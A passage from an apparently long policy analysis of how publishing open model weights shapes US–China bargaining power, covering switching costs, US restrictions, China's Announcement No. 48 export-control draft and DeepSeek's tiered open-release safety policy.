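| 3 months | 36 | 6 |
| 12 months | 198 | 78 |

The threat against a user with the weights is a sixth as strong as the threat against a hosted user if switching takes three months, and about two-fifths as strong if it takes a year. A state that publishes weights can therefore gain some power to coerce, provided its users find it hard to switch.

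Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China is trying to bring this about. In her view, countries come to depend more on the next release, and on the chips, cloud services and trained engineers around the model, than on the weights they already have. She compares this with telecoms in Ethiopia, where the Chinese company ZTE offered $1.5 billion in state credit in 2006 to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but the government lost so much leverage that it later had to split a contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

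There are early signs of the same approach in AI. DeepSeek designed a data format for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day it came out. Huawei has pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. Publishing weights can also bring a company customers it could later cut off. Sharma cites reports that Moonshot's paid API revenue tripled after it released Kimi K3. The model's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement.

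But Sharma herself calls the dependence shallow for now. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and a ministry could switch to an American model within months. Developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately use a mix of Chinese and American models. The first row of the table is closer to the present than the second.

China would also have trouble threatening to withhold its next model from just one country. Anthropic can close a single customer's account, but once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. To exclude Kenya, China would have to stop the model from being published at all, or have the licence exclude Kenya and hope that Kenya complied. Meta's licence banned military use of Llama, but Chinese army researchers used it anyway. Chips and cloud services are easier to withhold from one country, but a state can sell those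 without publishing any weights.

The US still has plenty of influence over countries that choose Chinese models. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

### Claims of an American lead

Publishing weights also lets a rival measure how far behind a state is and publicize the result. CAISI, part of Lutnick's Commerce Department, has estimated the lag of several Chinese models in months. When it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Lutnick said it showed that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His message was for third countries and American companies as much as for Beijing, and the scores made it more persuasive.

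Officials have also claimed a US lead without referring to tests. In May 2026, when Bessent announced plans for AI talks with China, he called the two countries "AI superpowers" but the US "the undisputed leader", according to Semafor. He thus presented the talks to Americans as something their government could safely do. When Lutnick's department lifted the controls on Fable 5, he said that it had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). He thus used the American lead to justify letting foreigners have the model, less than three weeks after ordering Anthropic to keep it from them.

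Publishing weights weakens China's negotiating position when others can measure how far its models lag, because Beijing then has less room to exaggerate what it has. A state that publishes its weights can't easily bluff about its models as the Soviet Union could about its bombers in the 1950s.

A state loses less bargaining power by publishing weights than it might seem, though, because rivals can test models without the weights. CAISI and UK AISI measured Kimi K3's hacking skill before its weights were out, so a Chinese company would have to keep its models from foreign customers altogether to avoid such tests. According to Gordon, DeepSeek also volunteered an estimate that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier. Openness makes good results believable too. When Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of GPT-6 Astra, nobody had to rely on Moonshot's own claims. A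 state that is catching up can benefit from letting its rival measure the gap, and it can still bluff about internal models.

### Where American restrictions stand

Chinese models have become a target in Washington because of their success abroad, but the measures in force are narrower than the debate suggests. According to Sharma, Congress has so far acted only through the government's own purchasing. The defence act of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, and other rules cover federal contracts and state government devices. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* notes that Z.ai was already on a US trade blacklist when it released GLM-5.2, but Nvidia offered the model anyway.

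The administration considered going further after Kimi K3 came out. By early September, it was reportedly weighing adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which would restrict what American suppliers could sell to the company, and issuing an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". In October, Zhou found that Washington was still not banning Chinese open-weight models. November's tighter rules on renting advanced chips abroad make it harder for Chinese companies to train new models but don't prevent anyone from using existing ones. As of early December, the United States appears to have no general ban on downloading or running Chinese weights.

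A ban on downloads would be hard to write and harder to enforce, and Sharma doubts it would be lawful. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural telephone networks, and the approved costs later reached $4.98 billion. The government could find that equipment, but it has no list of the computers that hold a copy of Qwen.

Publication has also given Chinese developers allies in American industry. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter in July warning against broad restrictions on open models. The letter did not mention China, according to CNAS. The signatories have their own interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Meta publishes some. But a ban on Chinese weights would hurt many of them too.

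Publishing weights probably did not cause the restrictions. Washington acted against Huawei's network equipment and put heavy tariffs on Chinese electric cars, though neither was free to copy. A successful hosted Chinese service would probably have met even tougher measures, because American users' data would pass through a Chinese company's computers and the government could block the service. However, CNAS lists weak safeguards among its reasons for restricting Chinese models, and publishing weights makes that problem worse.

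### Power over whom

Publishing weights has given China some power over third countries, mostly the power to attract. Governments that felt exposed by the June order now have an alternative. China gets goodwill and a better chance of setting standards, but little ability to punish governments that disagree with it. Much of the power that the US loses goes to the third countries. A ministry with the weights of both Qwen and Muse Spark Open can bargain harder with both Washington and Beijing because it can walk away from either. If switching gets slower as more engineers and software come to depend on Chinese models, more of that power will pass to China.

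Publishing weights gives bargaining power over American companies mainly to Chinese developers. Their cheap models put pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices, and companies like Nvidia now have a reason to lobby against a ban on them. Beijing can't easily use this to make demands. Nvidia won't ask Anthropic to open its internal models to Chinese testers just because Nvidia offers GLM-5.2, and an American company that has already downloaded the weights has nothing to fear from a Chinese threat to withdraw them.

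Publishing weights has probably weakened China's position, on balance, in talks about internal models. As in the worked bargain, China can no longer trade access to a model it has released, and Washington knows roughly how far that model is behind US ones. Wide use of Qwen in Africa or Southeast Asia doesn't make up for this, because users there have no say over what Anthropic shows to foreign governments.

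Washington can't achieve Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors by itself while Chinese companies publish strong ones. Any agreement on this therefore needs Beijing, though that doesn't entitle Chinese officials to see anything in return. China's bargaining power comes from what it might agree to do about future releases. The weights already on Hugging Face add to that power only by making a promise about later ones more valuable.

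The members of the World AI Cooperation Organization could also jointly ask what the most powerful unreleased models can do. Washington would find a request from thirty-eight governments harder to dismiss than one from China alone. There is no public sign of such a request, and Beijing may not want one, because the same governments could fairly ask what MiniMax removed from M4.

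## Can a state recover bargaining power by holding back its next models?

Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro now that their weights are public, so Beijing can only bargain with models that Chinese companies haven't published yet. It could threaten to stop releases, promise to limit them, or withhold some models and offer private access to them. All of these require control over what companies publish, which Beijing began to build in 2026.

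### From the July meetings to the October draft

On July 7, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met domestic AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models. According to RANE's *China: Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), the restrictions might cover both open-weight and closed models. The officials also considered making it an offence under the National Security Law to leak a company's model technology.

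According to another press report that month, summarised in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, MOFCOM had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights while letting overseas customers use the hosted models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the talks also covered unreleased models. Such a limit would have ended the kind of access CAISI used to test GLM-5.2, without costing the companies their foreign API revenue.

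Beijing had not decided anything at that point. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* found only reports of meetings and one unofficial proposal, from a roundtable of legal scholars. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Tiers like these would help Beijing negotiate, because it could move one model up or down a tier without giving up its general support for openness. But Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, and Webster thought Beijing was still undecided.

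### What Announcement No. 48 changes

China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), issued Announcement No. 48 with the Ministry of Science and Technology on October 16. In the draft part of the announcement, the ministries propose adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those whose export China prohibits or restricts. The public could comment until November 15, and it is unclear whether the ministries have since issued a final list.

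The other part, a temporary registration rule, took effect immediately and lasts until the revised list takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. It must report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The rule also covers exports already under way.

The form suits a sale better than a publication, because a file on Hugging Face has no single recipient, but companies have used it for open releases anyway. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for overseas use, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global*. The rule has not stopped major releases. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights within three weeks of the announcement.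 But Beijing can use the rule to learn what a company plans to release before the weights are out, which it would need to know to hold anything back.

Under the draft, companies would need a licence to export restricted technologies and could not export prohibited ones at all. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that a large model's core technology would become restricted if it met any one of three tests:

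- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The table applies these tests to five Chinese models. The entry for M4 is an inference from its size.

| Model | Test it meets | Exempt because already public? |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Parameters | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Parameters | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) | Ranking | Yes |
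| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Parameters | No, because Baidu has kept it closed |
| MiniMax M4 (2.74 trillion parameters) | Parameters | Not until MiniMax publishes the weights |

The computing test probably matters least for now. M4 has 66 billion active parameters, so by the usual rule of thumb MiniMax would have reached 10^26 operations only after training it on

10^26 / (6 × 66 × 10^9) ≈ 250 trillion tokens

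That is more than eight times the 30 trillion in the earlier example. Designs like M4's keep the amount of computing low while the total size grows, so they reach the size limit first. The ranking test can catch an unusually good smaller model, but its effect depends on whose ranking officials use. The limits may also change, since the ministry promises in its question-and-answer text to take outdated technologies off the list.

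The draft would put few restrictions on companies that publish weights. It exempts technology that is already public, and a new open-source release would qualify for an automatic licence, which a company could get almost as soon as it filed, according to Xinhua. The controls would not cover hosted services or small versions of a model that run on a user's own device. But a company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, with easier terms if the servers were part of its own cloud.

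Under these rules, Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to install a new restricted model on the servers of one Brazilian bank, but would get a nearly automatic licence to publish the same weights for the whole world, including CAISI. A government that planned to bargain with model weights is unlikely to have written the rules this way.

The draft seems better designed to stop foreign companies from acquiring Chinese technology privately. 荣 traces the draft partly to Manus, a start-up that built an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. Cui Fan, a trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), similarly says the list helps keep foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies.

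The draft would still require a licence, even though it would be granted automatically. If the draft becomes law, Beijing could end the automatic treatment for one class of models without changing the rest of the system. The announcement therefore brings Beijing closer to being able to threaten a halt, although in the draft it chose the opposite of the download limit that officials had discussed in July.

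Beijing also promises easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization when they need technology for training, sharing or joint rule-making. In principle, it could license a restricted model to Kenya and refuse it to the United States, but the more of the 38 members that held the weights, the more likely one of them would leak a copy or let American testers examine it. Beijing could exclude the US more reliably if the model ran on a cloud that a Chinese company controlled.

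### DeepSeek's separate approvals

DeepSeek published its own limits on December 3, in a 12-page summary of how it manages the most serious risks from its models. Because the filters on its servers don't come with a download, DeepSeek approves hosting a model separately from publishing its weights, and it retests the model with the filters off before publishing.

According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. The second question matters because a model that can deceive people may not tend to do so. The third is harder to answer for an open-weight model than for a hosted service.

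DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading hosted ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It ignores overall rankings, so a model that is mediocre in general can still fall into the strictest tier for cyberattacks.

| Tier | Compared with other models in one area of risk | What DeepSeek needs before publishing the weights |
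|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | The usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the leading hosted ones | An analysis of the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as the leading hosted models | Documented evidence of a safe margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

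DeepSeek draws on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for its red lines. It defines each line by where the model runs, who poses the threat and what the model would enable them to do, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that the committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Outside experts can take part at the company's invitation.

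The tiers are relative, so a model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a hacking test, the best hosted one scores 75, and DeepSeek has a new model that scores 50, which puts it in L2. If Moonshot publishes a model the next day that scores 55, DeepSeek's model drops to L1. This is sensible because attackers gain little from a model weaker than one they already have. But it also means that each company's release, including one from Meta, makes the next company's release easier.

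The policy may not be stable. 观察者网 noticed on December 4 that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, for unclear reasons. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that AI companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with business. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. If it withholds a model, outsiders may have no way to check why.

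### A cap on American open models

The Washington Post has reported on a US idea to cap American open-weight models at the level of Chinese ones. The reasoning is probably similar to DeepSeek's, that an American model adds little danger if an equally strong Chinese one is already available. CAISI estimates that Chinese models are six to eight months behind the best American ones overall, so under the cap Meta could publish models about as good as the best American ones were that much earlier.

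Such a cap would tie one state's openness to the other's, a condition Chinese companies have never placed on their releases. The cap differs from the nuclear test pause Schelling described, in which each side held back because the other did. It would only set a maximum, so it would not oblige any American company to publish a model. It would also give Chinese testers no access to hosted or internal models.

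Capping American open-weight models at the score of the best Chinese one could also give Beijing more power than it has now. Suppose the best Chinese open-weight model scores 50, so Meta has to wait to release its own model, which scores 60. DeepSeek has a model that scores 52, which its own policy classes as L2, a level that requires its ethics committee to approve the release. If the committee agrees, the American limit rises to 52. If it refuses, and no other Chinese company releases a model that scores above 50, both countries' open models stay at 50. Chinese companies, and the ministry that licenses them, would in effect decide what Meta and Nvidia could publish.

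China risks losing users to American open models whenever it holds back its own. A cap on the capability of American open models would leave those users with none stronger than the Chinese models they already had, so Beijing could stop releases with less risk of losing them. A cap is also hard to reconcile with the Trump administration's support for American open models.

### How much a halt would hurt the United States

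If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, American knowledge of those models would gradually go out of date. Suppose analysts know only that a Chinese company's internal model gains between 40 and 75 points a month on CAISI's scale. OpenAI's models recently gained about 58 a month. The table shows the internal model's chance of completing a task that the last published model completes 10% of the time.

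| Time since the last published model | Internal model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 to 15% |
| 3 months | 18 to 29% |
| 6 months | 31 to 60% |
| 12 months | 64 to 95% |

After six months, analysts could no longer tell whether the model would succeed a third of the time or more than half. A threat to delay releases therefore gives a state little bargaining power unless the delay would last several months, and by then the company would also be losing users.

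The loss would also be smaller if the company offered the new model as a hosted service, which both the July proposal and the October draft would leave open to foreigners. American testers would lose white-box access, but they would still have a rough idea of what the model could do, as they did with Kimi K3. Beijing could prevent that only by cutting off foreign customers too.

Some people in Washington, probably including Bessent and the analysts at CNAS, would welcome a halt to releases. Nvidia and the others who signed July's letter defending open models would welcome it less. The worked bargain assumed that a halt would make the closed state worse off by 3. If a halt would instead make it better off by 1, because fewer criminals would have strong models, the threat would leave it with nothing to gain from an agreement.

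Beijing might then do better to offer to hold back future models in exchange for concessions. Its warning that Chinese companies would keep publishing if the talks failed would be credible, because most of them want to publish anyway. But once Beijing had asked for concessions in return for stopping, it would find it hard to keep presenting the releases as a gift to the world. MacCarthy and Schonander's objection to pressing China on open models applies here too.

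### What China would lose

How much China loses depends on how much it withholds. It could credibly threaten to withhold only its flagship models, because most downloads are of small models and Alibaba has already withheld Qwen4-Max. This would also cover the models that CAISI most wants to test.

Even a limited halt would have drawbacks. If American customers won't accept a Chinese API, a hosted flagship might not replace the users the company lost. Foreign governments would keep the models they had already downloaded, but they couldn't be sure of getting the next one. If Beijing stopped a release to put pressure on Washington, it would affect them much as the American order of June affected users of Fable 5. Some would turn to Muse Spark Open, which they can also run on their own servers.

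China would lose far more by stopping all releases, because developers around the world adapt its small models and Beijing has promised technology to the members of its new organisation. Washington would have good reason to doubt that China would go that far just to see an American internal model.

Beijing would also have to say what the US must do for releases to resume. None of the known restrictions depends on American behaviour. If Anthropic opened an L3 model to inspectors, DeepSeek would not publish one in return, and the draft export rules don't mention access to foreign models. Unless the US knows what would bring the releases back, holding back models gives it no reason to offer anything.

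### Safety reasons and bargaining reasons

China's stated reasons are mostly about safety. In its question-and-answer text, the ministry describes the AI controls as a way to keep dangerous technology from non-state groups and to keep AI under human control, and it denies that they target any country. The items on software that writes malware and finds security flaws fit that account. The general tests for large models fit it less well, because they use size, computing power and a place in the world's top ten, which measure how advanced a model is. A harmless model could meet these tests while a smaller one that is excellent at hacking does not.

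Companies on both sides have held back for safety without asking another government for anything. MiniMax weakened the public version of M4. According to 刘, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, and OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Not every Chinese delay, then, is a move in the negotiations.

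The event that ends a delay is a better guide to its motive. A company that holds back a model because it is dangerous can be expected to release it after better test results, or once equally capable open models exist. If the state holds it back for leverage, the release should follow a concession, such as looser chip controls. As written, DeepSeek's policy is clearly of the first kind. The export rules could serve either purpose, and nobody will know which until Beijing refuses a licence and later grants it.

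If Beijing says a model is too dangerous to publish, it can't offer to publish it in exchange for chips without admitting that danger was not the real reason for holding it back. It could offer supervised private access instead. For example, MiniMax could let CAISI examine the full version of M4 on a sealed machine in a third country, on condition that Chinese testers could examine an American internal model in the same way. Unlike the releases so far, that offer would clearly be a concession. Holding the model back would also keep it away from criminals, so Beijing would not have to choose between its safety policy and its bargaining position.
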